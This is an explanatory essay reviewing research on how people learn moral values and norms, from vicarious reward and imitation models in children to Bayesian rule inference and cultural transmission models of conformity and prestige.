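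Vicarious reinforcement is another possible explanation. If a child enjoys seeing someone else get a reward, she may come to value the disc because she has seen it together with the other child's pleasure. Something like this happens in rats. *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats* cites evidence that rats make high-pitched calls associated with pleasure when they see another rat rewarded. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* (Joiner, Piva and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which rats released more dopamine when they saw another rat get a reward than when the reward went into an empty box, but less than when they got one themselves.

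Rigoli describes an experiment by Arenson (1976) that makes this explanation plausible for children too. Some children watched other children see a light and then get a reward. Afterwards, the children who had watched were more likely than a control group to do something that turned on the light, even though the light no longer led to a reward. But Arenson did not run a devaluation test, so these children may have wanted the light only as a means to the reward.

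Rigoli thinks the children wanted the discs for their own sake, because they had not seen anyone pair the discs with food or toys. But they could see the adults giving discs to another child who was working, so they may have concluded that a disc meant "well done" and wanted it as a means to approval. An experimenter could test this by making it clear that the discs no longer had anything to do with doing well, and seeing whether the children still wanted them.

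Even if copying does not depend on seeing a reward, children may have learned from experience that copying brings rewards. In *Vicarious Reinforcement Is a Result of Earlier Learning* (1995), Cigales found that preschoolers copied choices they had seen someone else rewarded for, except when what they saw conflicted with their own experience of which choices brought rewards. She concluded that vicarious reinforcement depends on earlier learning.

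The disc experiments show that a worthless object can become desirable to a child who sees other children get it, but they don't show that she wants it for its own sake or because someone else wants it.

### What changes when we watch someone choose

If a person adopts someone else's preference, that preference should affect more than her next choice. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, tested this with adults who repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols. They won or lost a point with each choice, and one symbol won more often than the other.

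On some trials, participants saw which symbol another player chose, but not whether it won. They thought the player was a fellow participant, but a computer generated the choices. A skilled player picked the better symbol 80% of the time, and an unskilled one picked it 20%.

Najar and colleagues compared three accounts of how watching a demonstrator affects the watcher. In all three, people learn from the points they earn themselves by the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In the equations below, d is the symbol the demonstrator has chosen, Q(d) is the value the watcher attaches to it, and π(d) is the probability that the watcher will choose it.

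On the decision-biasing account, watching makes her more likely to choose the same symbol next time, but does not change its value for her:

new π(d) = π(d) + αᵢ(1 − π(d))

On the model-based account, she builds up a separate estimate, Q_D, of how much the demonstrator values each symbol, and consults it when she chooses:

new Q_D(d) = Q_D(d) + α_D(1 − Q_D(d))

On the value-shaping account, the demonstrator's choice changes the value she attaches to the symbol herself, as if seeing the choice were a reward of 1:

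new Q(d) = Q(d) + αᵢ(1 − Q(d))

Suppose symbols A and B both have a value of 0 for her, so she is equally likely to choose either, and then she sees the demonstrator choose A. Let αᵢ be 0.2 and α_D be 0.1.

With decision biasing, her chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 60% (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5). With the model-based account, her estimate of how much the demonstrator values A rises from 0 to 0.1. If this moves her 20% of the way towards always choosing the symbol he seems to prefer, her chance of choosing A also rises to 60%.

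With value shaping, A's value for her rises from 0 to 0.2. A standard formula turns the difference between the two values into a probability:

π(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q(A) − Q(B))))

Here β measures how strongly values affect choices. If β is 2, her chance of choosing A is 60% once more. (Najar and colleagues also allowed for a tendency to repeat the last choice, which this example leaves out.)

The differences appear later. The last column below shows the chance that her second choice after watching is A, assuming she learned nothing from the first.

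| Account | What watching changes | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision biasing | Her next choice | 60% | 50% |
| Model-based imitation | Her estimate of the demonstrator's values | 60% | 60% |
| Value shaping | Her own value for A | 60% | 60% |

The two accounts also predict different effects from repeated demonstrations. If she sees the demonstrator choose A twice before she chooses, value shaping raises A's value to 0.36 and her chance of choosing it to 67%. Decision biasing in its original form leaves her chance at 60%, because the bias from one demonstration doesn't carry over to the next.

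Najar and colleagues ran the experiment with 24 people and then with 44 more. When the demonstrator was skilled, they estimated that value shaping was the best account of about 90% of participants in the first experiment and nearly all of them in the second. When the demonstrator was unskilled, a model without imitation did best. They also analysed an earlier experiment in which 302 participants had watched the recorded choices of real people. Value shaping was again the best account of most participants, but only an estimated 53%.

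The evidence against decision biasing is stronger than the evidence against the model-based account. Even an improved version of decision biasing, in which repeated demonstrations add up, wrongly predicted that a demonstration would influence the second choice less than the first. The model-based account correctly predicted that the influence would last, but it fitted the choices less well overall than value shaping did. Najar and colleagues still accept that people may well build a model of someone else when they have a reason to.

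Participants learned less from the demonstrator's choices than from their own points, even when he was doing better than they were. They also seem to have judged his skill by whether he agreed with them. The model that best fitted the first two experiments was a version of value shaping in which participants copy the demonstrator more after he chooses the symbol they currently prefer, and less after he chooses the other. If people treat moral examples the same way, they will mostly copy people who already share their values.

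Value shaping doesn't necessarily show that watching others changes what people value, although Najar and colleagues write that people would adopt others' preferences "as their own". Participants were choosing symbols to win points, which affected how much money they received, and they knew that each symbol was worth the same to both players. As Rigoli points out, they may have learned only that the demonstrator's symbol was more likely to win points. In that case they copied his choice because he seemed to know better, like the girl who thinks that shopkeepers count the till.

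Najar and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the task. Because each choice led straight to its outcome, they could not tell whether watching someone else choose had changed the reward itself, the value of the symbol or just the tendency to choose it. A devaluation test would help as well. The experimenters could announce that points no longer counted and see whether participants still favoured the symbol that person had chosen. Even if they did, they would lose nothing by preferring one abstract symbol to another, whereas a nurse can lose her job for being honest.

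### Knowing what someone wants without wanting it

People can also learn from others whose preferences they don't share. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) had 43 people watch others play slot machines that dispensed food. Participants first learned the food preferences of two players, one with tastes like their own and one with very different tastes. They then saw which machines each player chose, but never which foods came out. Occasionally they chose a machine themselves, knowing they might have to eat what it produced.

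Copying the player with similar tastes would have worked well, but copying the player with different tastes would have led participants to the foods they liked least. Participants still picked the machine that was best for them about equally often in both cases, though they made more mistakes overall when they watched the player with different tastes.

Collette and colleagues compared several explanations of these choices. One was a form of imitation in which participants could reverse what they had learned when the player's tastes were opposite to their own. Another was inverse reinforcement learning, working backwards from someone's choices to the rewards behind them. For example, a participant who hates crisps, and knows that the player loves them and keeps choosing the left-hand machine, would infer that this machine probably gives crisps and avoid it. Inverse reinforcement learning explained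 almost every participant's choices better than imitation did.

Brain scans supported the same conclusion. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, varied with how good a choice was for the player being watched, whether or not the participant shared the player's tastes. Collette and colleagues found no region where activity varied with how good the player's choices would have been for the participant.

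So people can work out what someone else wants, and use this knowledge, without wanting it themselves, as a detective does when predicting what a thief will steal. If imitative incentive learning exists, something must determine which ends people adopt and which they only recognise. The other person's similarity or status may partly determine this, since Joiner and colleagues report that both affect how much people and other primates learn from others. But neither the disc experiments nor the symbol experiments explain why a girl might adopt her father's honesty but not his interest in golf.

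### Adults who don't practise what they preach

In 1970 James Bryan and Nancy Walbek published experiments on a moral behavior, giving to people in need. They compared the influence of what an adult said about giving with that of what the adult did. Children watched an adult play a game, win prizes, and either give some to charity or keep them all. The adult also recommended generosity or greed, or said nothing about either. The children then played the game and decided what to do with their own winnings.

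Children gave more if they had seen the adult give, but what the adult had said made little difference. An adult who praised generosity but kept everything therefore did little to make them more generous, at least by this measure.

J. Philippe Rushton got a similar result in 1975, with tokens that children could keep or donate to a child in poverty. Their giving depended mainly on what the adult had done. When the children played the game again about two months later, those who had seen a generous adult still tended to give more. Such a lasting effect from one short demonstration would be hard to explain if the children had been copying the adult automatically.

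Preaching may have effects that these experiments didn't detect. Each child heard a few sentences from an adult she barely knew, while parents repeat themselves for years and often give reasons. A child who hears that people ought to share from someone who doesn't share may also learn the norm without following it, so how much she gives would be a poor measure of what she has learned, as in Bandura's experiment with the treats.

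It is also unclear what the children learned from the generous adult. They may have come to care more about poor children, or they may have learned how much people normally give in this game, or that an adult would think badly of them if they kept everything. Any of these could explain why the effect lasted two months, because the children were playing the same game. It would be better evidence that they had come to care more if they also became generous in ways the adult had never demonstrated, such as giving up their playtime to help a classmate.

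## How do children infer rules that nobody has taught them?

A girl who sees her father hand back extra change learns what he did. She may also conclude that people must do the same, even if he never says so. That conclusion goes beyond what she saw, because people do many things they don't have to do. Her father also whistles on the way home, for example, and she doesn't mind when other people don't.

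To find out whether a two-year-old thinks something has to be done a certain way, psychologists let her see someone do it differently and watch whether she objects, since they can't just ask her.

### Objecting to a puppet

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, showed children some made-up games. In one, an adult used a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter, and called this "daxing". She also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, but treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet, Max, announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board.

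In the control condition, the adult showed the child both methods without naming either or treating one as a mistake. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, then tipped the board as before. Children who objected because they liked the bat better would have objected just as much here.

The researchers tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds in both conditions. The three-year-olds often corrected Max when he had made a mistake, with remarks like "No! It does not go like this!", and rarely when he hadn't. The two-year-olds showed no clear difference in such remarks. But when the researchers also counted plain commands such as "Take the stick!", the younger children showed a similar pattern.

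In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds learned a game in which players rolled a coloured block like a die and then pushed other blocks through holes in a wall. This time Max always built something with the blocks instead. The children objected much more when he had said he was joining the game than when he had said he would rather build. They seemed to understand that the rules of a game apply only to people who are playing it. Two-year-olds who learned a simpler version also objected more when Max had said he would play.

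### A rule from a bag of rubbish

An adult had taught these children the games. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested whether three-year-olds would infer a rule without being taught it.

In one of their experiments, an adult found some rubbish on the child's chair and put it in a rubbish bag. Later someone took out a few pieces, laughed at them, and did something pointless, such as using a piece of wood to push a damaged snail shell forwards. A puppet that had been asleep then pushed the shell differently, by putting the wood on top of it. The result was much the same.

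Some children saw an adult perform the first action for their benefit ("Look!"). Others saw a stranger at another table do it on purpose without paying them any attention, or do it by accident ("Oops!"). In an earlier experiment the objects had come from the adult's own bag, and some were proper tools. Each experiment had 48 children, 16 in each condition, and each child had four opportunities to object. These were the average numbers of objections:

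| How the child saw the action | Objects from the adult's bag | Rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| An adult showed it to her | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| A stranger did it on purpose | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| A stranger did it by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

After seeing a stranger do something once on purpose, children objected about 28% of the time in the first experiment and 20% in the second, compared with 9% and 5% when the stranger had done it by accident. Schmidt and his colleagues conclude that three-year-olds readily infer that everyone should do what they have seen one person do.

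Most of the time, though, the children let the puppet carry on. Some may have been too shy to object. Rakoczy and colleagues found that children who seldom corrected Max during simple warm-up tasks also tended to object less during the games. Others may not have inferred a rule. The researchers also counted showing the puppet the original action as a protest, though a child might have done this just to be helpful.

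Schmidt and colleagues suggest that children infer a rule only when an action has no obvious purpose, so that doing it in that particular way seems to be the point. This could also explain why children copy useless steps when they open a puzzle box.

### What does an objection mean?

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, because breaking them doesn't wrong anyone. Someone who moves a rook diagonally is just no longer playing chess. Likewise, a child who tells Max "It does not go like this" may mean only that Max isn't playing the game of daxing. The paper therefore argues that we can learn little from studies of games about how children come to understand norms.

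In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) offers a simpler explanation, which is that children protest because of a prediction error. They expected one action and saw another, and the mismatch bothered them. This could explain even the experiment in which Max built with the blocks. He led the children to expect daxing when he said he was going to dax, and building when he said he would rather build.

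An experimenter could separate surprise from disapproval by using a puppet that breaks the rules every time. After a while, its mistakes would no longer surprise the child. If she kept objecting, it would probably be because she thought the puppet was doing something wrong.

### What Hibbles are supposed to do

Children also infer rules from what members of a group have in common. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So it is, so it shall be*, introduced children and adults to two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, that differed in harmless ways, such as which toys they played with. The researchers then showed participants individuals who didn't match their group, such as a Hibble who played with the toys Glerks usually played with.

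Children aged 4 to 13 thought it was bad for a Hibble, a member of a fictional group, to act differently from other Hibbles, according to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*. Older children disapproved less than younger ones, and adults did not judge in the same way. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* reports a similar tendency among children in mainland China.

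*Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, a set of studies with 747 children and adults, found that children aged 4 to 9 also said it was wrong for an animal to behave unlike the rest of its kind. Few people would think that an animal has agreed to any rules, so the children may have had a general idea of how a proper member of any category behaves, not only of how people in a group should behave.

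Tworek and Cimpian attribute the step from "is" to "ought" to how people explain what they see. People tend to explain a custom by something about the things involved and overlook its history. For example, a child may think that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, so giving roses seems good. In five studies with 629 children and adults, the researchers found evidence that this habit of explanation leads people to see value in whatever is usual.

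### Choosing between a narrow rule and a broad one

Once a child suspects there is a rule, she still has to work out what it covers, as did the girl whose grandparents valued tradition. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that children can do this using a principle that also helps them learn what words mean.

Suppose a friend has a four-sided die and a twelve-sided die. He picks one without showing you, rolls it three times, and calls out 3, 1 and 4. Either die could have produced these numbers, but the twelve-sided die would probably have produced at least one number above 4. So he probably rolled the four-sided die.

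This is the size principle. When several possibilities fit the evidence, the evidence favours the one that allows for fewer outcomes, and favours it more strongly with each new example. If a rule covers a certain number of kinds of behaviour, and each is equally likely to turn up as an example, then the probability of any particular series of n examples is:

P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of kinds covered)ⁿ

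Suppose a girl at nursery sees a teacher tell off three children, one for hitting, one for biting and one for pushing. She considers two rules. The narrow one is "don't hurt anyone", which covers 4 kinds of act: hitting, biting, pushing and kicking. The broad one is "don't hurt anyone or let anyone get hurt", which covers 12 kinds of behaviour: the same 4 acts, plus 8 ways of failing to prevent harm, such as not warning someone about a wet floor.

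Under the narrow rule, the probability of these three examples is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Under the broad rule it is (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 27 to 1.

Her confidence also depends on what she believed before. In Bayesian learning, a person multiplies her earlier odds by how many times more probable the evidence is under one rule than under the other. If she had thought the two rules equally likely, she would now think the narrow one 27 times as likely as the broad one. If she had thought the broad rule 9 times as likely, she would still favour the narrow one by 3 to 1.

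### Doing harm and allowing it

This could explain why people find it easier to learn rules against doing harm than rules against allowing it. A rule against doing harm covers fewer kinds of behaviour, and most violations children hear about are things someone did. A child could learn to distinguish doing harm from allowing it without an inborn moral grammar or any special emotional reaction to harmful acts.

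Nichols and colleagues tested this by giving people examples of behaviour that broke an unfamiliar rule. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about their paper, people who saw examples of someone causing a bad outcome applied the rule to other ways of causing bad outcomes, but not to failing to prevent them.

However, the calculation assumes that the child is equally likely to hear of any violation. A teacher can easily see one child bite another, but may never find out that a child failed to warn someone. If teachers only notice the 4 kinds of act, the girl would see the same three tellings-off whichever rule the teacher had in mind. A child who took this into account would learn nothing from the tellings-off about which rule was right.

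The size principle also needs several examples to have much effect. After only one, the odds in the nursery would favor the narrow rule by 3 to 1. Yet Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that people needed to see only a single violation to infer that a rule prohibited causing an outcome but not allowing it to happen. They suggest that people expect such rules because most of the rules they already know are like this. If the girl had learned from other rules to favor a narrow rule by 9 to 1, a single example would raise those odds to 27 to 1.

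An innate bias would produce the same quick inference as an expectation learned from other rules. But if people learn the expectation, someone who grows up with many rules against allowing things to happen should be readier than most to interpret a new rule broadly. An innate bias alone would not produce this difference.

In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols uses statistical learning to explain other features of morality, including the belief that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. A child who hears nearly all rules as prohibitions can reasonably infer that everything else is allowed. The three-year-olds who objected to a new way of pushing a snail shell don't seem to have applied this principle.

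Nichols's account explains well how a child could choose between possible rules on very little evidence. But she must first suppose that the teacher is enforcing some rule, and think of "hurting" and "letting someone get hurt" as things it might forbid. Inferring a rule statistically also cannot make her care about following it.

### Learning whose welfare matters

Much of morality is about balancing one person's interests against another's, and few parents tell their children exactly how to do it. *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes a model of how children might learn this.

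In their model, people make moral decisions by giving a weight to each person's welfare. In simplified form, the value of an option is:

value = (weight of person 1 × effect on person 1) + (weight of person 2 × effect on person 2) + …

Suppose a mother gives up her afternoon to drive a neighbour to hospital. The trip lowers her welfare by 3 units and raises the neighbour's by 5. If she gives her own welfare a weight of 1, the trip is worth making only if she gives the neighbour's a weight of at least 3/5. Her daughter can infer this minimum weight from the decision. If the mother would not do the same for a stranger, the daughter can infer that her mother probably gives a stranger's welfare a weight below 3/5. She can't be certain, because people sometimes act against their own values.

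The daughter also looks for principles behind the weights, such as caring more about relatives or treating everyone alike. She can then use a few observations to predict how her mother would treat people her mother has never met.

So far she has only learned what her mother values, much as people watching others play slot machines learned which foods the players liked without coming to like those foods themselves. In the model, the child then moves her own weights towards those of the people she cares about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gives the neighbour a weight of 0.2 and infers that her mother gives a weight of 0.6. If she moves halfway, which is also an arbitrary choice, her new weight is 0.4. She would move less towards the weights of someone who mattered less to her. She also adjusts her principles to fit her own feelings about particular people.

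This is one account of whose values a child adopts. It explains less about why she adopts them, because Kleiman-Weiner and his colleagues build the desire to align her values with other people's into the model. Their computer simulations showed that the model could learn this way from a few observations. To show that children do the same, an experimenter would have to measure how much children cared about various people before and after watching a parent's decisions.

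### Did people evolve to learn norms?

Many researchers think that natural selection gave people mental machinery specifically for learning norms. Heyes treats a model by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich as the standard version of this view. In their model, one mechanism detects a norm, works out what it requires, and passes it to a second mechanism. The second stores the norm and makes the person want to follow it for its own sake and to punish anyone who breaks it. On this view, people learn the content of their norms but inherit the machinery that learns and enforces them. Some supporters also think people inherit learning biases, such as a tendency to copy what most people do.

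Heyes disagrees about the mental processes involved. She thinks that norms depend partly on general processes shared with many other animals, such as learning from reward. People also reason explicitly about norms and comment on them. She thinks that children in each generation develop this ability through contact with adults, building it from general reasoning and an understanding of other minds. She calls it a "cognitive gadget". If she is right, adults pass on the ability to think about rules as well as the rules themselves.

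Every known culture has norms, and norms were important in human evolution. Supporters of an inherited mechanism for norms cite both facts, but neither proves that one exists. Children everywhere grow up among adults who correct them, so they could all develop the same ability by learning. People can also learn important things without having evolved a separate mechanism for each.

The evidence from young children is stronger. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, found that 11-month-olds showed pupil responses that suggested surprise when others rejected someone who had behaved like everyone else, or welcomed someone who had behaved differently. Nobody could have explained conformity to infants that young. But they could have learned to expect approval to follow conformity as they learn other regularities, and expecting this is not the same as thinking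 that people ought to conform.

People also follow norms when they have nothing to gain. In experiments, they share money with anonymous strangers they will never deal with again, and pay to punish people who have treated someone else unfairly. Sripada and Stich treat this motivation as part of the inherited mechanism. However, conditioned reinforcement can also make something desirable after its original reward has gone, and Heyes cites evidence that norms engage the brain's ordinary reward circuits. In *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* (2018), FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner likewise conclude that people probably learn moral norms through reinforcement.

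The findings about animals and the size principle fit Heyes's view better, because in both cases children seem to treat norms much as they treat other things they learn about. They don't rule out a specialised mechanism, which could make use of general learning. Heyes says she wants researchers to test the two accounts against each other, not to prove her own right. They would need to compare what children understand about norms with what their experience could have taught them. If children who had rarely been corrected or heard talk about rules understood norms as early as other children, this would be hard to explain without an inherited mechanism.

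### Knowing a rule without caring about it

In *I Should but I Won't* (Smith, Blake and Harris, 2013), children aged 3 to 8 said that both they and other children should share equally. But when they had something to share, only the 7- and 8-year-olds divided it equally.

When the researchers asked children what they would do, those aged 3 to 6 correctly predicted that they would favour themselves, even though they knew the norm. So these younger children probably hadn't meant to share and then given in to temptation. Smith and his colleagues suggest that as children get older, they give the norm more weight when following it means giving something up.

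Young children care about fairness when they are the ones who lose out. *The emergence of human prosociality* describes experiments in which five-year-olds refused an unfair split even though refusing left them with nothing. So children will give up their share to stop someone treating them unfairly about two years before they reliably give up their own advantage.

Children also have some desire to do things the accepted way. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to choose items for a tea party. An adult or another child then recommended different ones. The children gave up their own choice more often when the recommender said the items were the usual ones for a tea party than when she said she liked them. It made no difference whether the recommender was an adult or a child, which suggests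 the children weren't just obeying adults. But they gave up very little by following this norm.

Adults can also learn a rule without caring about it. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025) asked 130 adults which of two groups of hostages to save. Pictures of dice represented the groups, with small human figures inside the spots, and both groups always contained the same number of people. Some participants were told "correct" whenever they saved the group with fewer spots, and others whenever they saved the group with more. After 30 rounds they had learned the rule, and they kept following it when the feedback stopped. In a second experiment, following the rule sometimes meant saving fewer people. Participants already cared about saving lives, and in these cases they preferred to save more people.

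Researchers have suggested several ways a person who knows a rule might come to care about it, a process called internalization. *How we learn social norms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes internalization as the last of three stages. A newcomer to a city, for example, first notices what people do with their rubbish and guesses at the norm. She then corrects her guess when others approve or disapprove, which is a form of learning from prediction errors. Finally, she adds the norm to those she already holds. She may hold it as a moral value of her own, but she may instead treat it as something most people do or as a default she no longer thinks about.

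Deutchman and Yang describe internalization as tying a norm to a person's sense of who she is and which groups she belongs to. A boy who thinks of himself as someone who shares then has a reason to do so when nobody is looking. They also found that how much harm people saw in breaking a norm partly explained how much they wanted to follow it for its own sake. This suggests that a child could also begin to care about dividing things equally because she minds when other children are upset and notices that taking more than her share upsets them.

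Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner instead learned to reward itself as its caregiver had. All of these processes could help explain why children start sharing equally at 7 or 8. Smith and colleagues compared children of different ages, so they could not tell which process had changed any one child. Zhang and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time as they learn norms. Such a study could record how often four-year-olds' parents praise them for sharing, whether the children see themselves as generous, and how much they mind upsetting other children, then test which of these best predicts when they start sharing equally.

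## How much of a person's morality comes from their culture?

A child usually learns from a few dozen people, but millions of children are learning at once. Over generations, some values spread through a society and others die out, even if nobody sets out to teach them. Researchers use the term "cultural transmission" for the spread of beliefs, practices and values between people by social learning.

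If each child copied the values of an adult chosen at random, the share of people holding each value would change very little. In a village where 60% of adults thought it wrong to charge interest on a loan, about 60% of the next generation would think so too. The value would become more or less common only if something gave it an advantage or a disadvantage, such as a bias in whom children copy.

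### Following the majority

Conformist transmission is a tendency to adopt the most common view even more often than random copying would lead to. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson put this into an equation in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*:

p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the share of adults who hold a value, p′ is the share of the next generation who will hold it, and D, between 0 and 1, is the strength of conformity.

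The equation can be derived by assuming that each child learns from three adults chosen at random. If all three agree, she takes their view. If two think it wrong to charge interest, random copying would give her a 2/3 chance of thinking so too, and conformity raises this to 2/3 + D/3. If only one thinks so, conformity lowers her chance from 1/3 to 1/3 − D/3. Adding up these cases, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the equation.

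Suppose D is 0.3. In the village where 60% of adults hold the view, the next generation's share is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 61.4%. The share keeps growing and reaches 83% after ten generations. In a neighbouring village that starts at 40%, the share falls to 38.6% after one generation and 17% after ten. The two villages end up with opposite moral views, although neither view was better or brought anyone a greater reward.

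Conformity can also keep societies different when people move between them, because newcomers tend to adopt local views. Alex Mesoudi found in 2018, using computer models, that surprisingly little conformity among migrants is enough to preserve differences between groups.

It is harder to show that real people are conformists in Boyd and Richerson's sense. An experimenter has to show that a child copies a 60% majority more than 60% of the time. There is at least evidence that the number of people a child watches matters. In experiments reported in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025), children aged 4 to 8 shared more after watching two or three people share, but not after watching one person share several times.

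### Copying people whom others admire

Conformity alone would prevent any new value from spreading. If D, the strength of conformity, is 0.3, a value held by 10% of adults would be held by 7.8% of the next generation.

Prestige-biased transmission, a tendency to copy people whom others respect, can help a minority view to spread. Suppose that 10 of a town's 100 adults refuse to take bribes, and that people admire these ten so much that children copy each of them three times as often as anyone else. The ten then account for 30 of every 120 acts of copying, so 25% of the next generation would refuse bribes. (These numbers are invented.)

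Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that this bias is useful because a learner often can't judge for herself who is worth copying, but can see whom others pay attention to. Even young children use this clue. In a 2012 experiment by Maciej Chudek and colleagues, 3- and 4-year-olds saw bystanders watch one adult and ignore another. The children were more likely to copy the adult the bystanders had watched.

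Prestige may spread a behaviour without spreading the value behind it. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, give the example of someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut. He may have come to like the haircut for itself, or he may only want people to admire him too. Similarly, a young official who copies a respected judge's refusal of bribes may want to be honest, or he may want the judge's reputation. Rigoli and Lennon say that nobody yet knows when copying prestigious people leads someone to value something new for its own sake.

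### Backing up words with sacrifice

Admired people can also mislead. A landlord might preach patience to his tenants so that they don't complain about the rent. Henrich argued in 2009 that people protect themselves against this by looking for actions that would harm or disadvantage someone who didn't really hold the value. He called these actions credibility-enhancing displays. For example, you have much more reason to believe a man who says a strange mushroom is safe if he eats it himself.

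Suppose 80% of a religion's believers keep its fasts but only 10% of pretenders do. Seeing someone fast then multiplies the odds that he is sincere by eight. If believers and pretenders are equally likely to praise fasting, hearing him praise it doesn't change the odds.

Henrich claimed that people are more likely to adopt a value when they see others make sacrifices for it. This can help the value persist, because those who adopt it make sacrifices of their own, which the next generation sees. In his mathematical model, a group can maintain a practice this way even though it requires sacrifice and doesn't benefit the people who perform it.

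This claim fits Bryan and Walbek's finding that children copied an adult's generosity but took little notice of his preaching. It also fits a 2017 study by Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester, in which people who remembered their parents acting on their religion were more likely to believe in God. But believers may remember their parents as more devout than they were, and parents also pass on genes that may affect how religious their children become.

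In 2003 Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler found that nineteenth-century American religious communes tended to last longer if they demanded more sacrifices from their members. The sacrifices may have strengthened members' faith, as Henrich's account implies, or they may have kept out people who weren't committed. Sosis and Bressler did not find the same pattern in secular communes, so sacrifice alone does not seem to be enough to make a commune last longer.

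### When conditions change

None of this explains why a society's values change when its circumstances do. Rigoli and Lennon propose that a society's structure, including its laws, economy and technology, determines which things people experience together with reward or punishment. Through conditioned reinforcement, some of these things become ends, which people value for their own sake. People also learn from what they see or hear happen to others, including characters in folk tales, and they adopt other people's ends through imitative incentive learning.

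Rigoli and Lennon's main example is a serf in medieval France. He has to hand over part of his harvest to a lord, who also runs the local court. If he disobeys, the lord punishes him, and in time he comes to value obedience to authority for its own sake. He also sees his neighbours obey. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that he probably copies his neighbours more than he copies nobles, because people at the time believed that nobles were born very different from serfs. The values they list for the serf are hypothetical.

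A change in conditions would then change what people learn to want. In the fourteenth century the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and the peasants who survived could bargain harder with their landlords. Rigoli and Lennon cite historians who argue that peasants came to want freedom and autonomy as a result, and that the revolts of the following decades helped end serfdom in many places.

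However, peasants may have wanted freedom all along and revolted once they had a chance of winning it. In that case the plague changed their beliefs about what they could achieve, but not their values. The revolts are consistent with both explanations. If peasants had turned down offers of security or higher pay to keep their freedom, that would be better evidence of a new value.

People can also change the conditions that shape their values. Rigoli and Lennon cite Max Weber's argument that Protestants who valued thrift and accumulating wealth helped create capitalism. Once capitalism was established, their descendants may in turn have learned from it to value innovation and luxury.

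According to Rigoli and Lennon, imitation usually slows such changes. Just after conditions change, most people still hold the old values, so anyone who copies the majority will hold them too. Rigoli and Lennon speculate that this happened in the English textile industry at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when a few employers had learned from experience to value efficiency and innovation, while a larger number kept copying one another's respect for tradition and regulation. Imitation might also explain why some taboos survive long after any reward for keeping them has gone.

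In Boyd and Richerson's equation, when 10% of people hold a new value and D is 0.3, conformity reduces that share by about 2 percentage points per generation. The value spreads only if new experience leads more people than that to adopt it. Once more than half the population holds the value, conformity speeds its spread. A society could therefore resist a new value for generations and then adopt it quickly.

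Rigoli and Lennon think slow change is often useful, because the old values have worked reasonably well and people who share values find it easier to cooperate. But their framework organises known processes, and they present no new data. To test it, researchers would need to measure people's values before and after a change in conditions and check whether those who experienced new rewards changed first.

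### Learning values through words

A more speculative proposal, from 2023, gives language the central role. On this account, moral values are mainly concepts that people learn from what others say and only later connect with reward.

A girl's brain constantly learns to predict what she will see and hear, including what people will say next, much as the large language models behind chatbots learn to predict text. She hears "honest" alongside words like "good" and "trust", and "liar" alongside "shame". People talk so much about right and wrong that she forms a clear concept of honesty, and can predict which acts others will call honest, before she cares about being honest herself.

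Next, the concept becomes rewarding. Her parents have often smiled or hugged her when they called her good, so the word already has pleasant associations. These spread to ideas she hears mentioned with it, including honesty. Praise for telling the truth strengthens the connection.

She can then use the concept to make plans by asking herself what an honest person would do. The thought that she was honest can also act as an internal reward, which makes her more likely to think the same way next time.

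The account explains why people often hold sets of political opinions that have no logical connection. If a man approves of one policy, and the people around him keep mentioning it together with another, his approval may spread to the second. The account also implies that culture guides people most when they are safe and well fed, and that innate rewards should have more influence when they are in danger or hungry.

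Some evidence suggests that attitudes can spread through words alone. In 1958 Arthur and Carolyn Staats showed students the names of nationalities paired with spoken words. Students who repeatedly heard pleasant words with "Dutch" and unpleasant ones with "Swedish" later rated "Dutch" as more pleasant, and reversing the words had the opposite effect. But Monte Page argued in 1969 that students had worked out what the experimenters wanted and gave the expected answers. Even if the effect was real, mildly liking a word is very different from holding a moral value.

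Researchers have also found similarities between activity in the brain's language areas and the internal workings of language models. These similarities support the idea that people learn language partly by prediction, but they don't show how people come to care about anything. The proposal's author warned that it goes far beyond what scientists have established and is almost certainly wrong in many respects, but still believed its central idea. A rival view is that innate rewards do more to determine which of these concepts a person will care about.

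Toddlers who can barely speak will help a stranger reach something he has dropped. Their motive can hardly come from language, although language could still shape what they later think they owe to strangers.

### Sharing in eight societies

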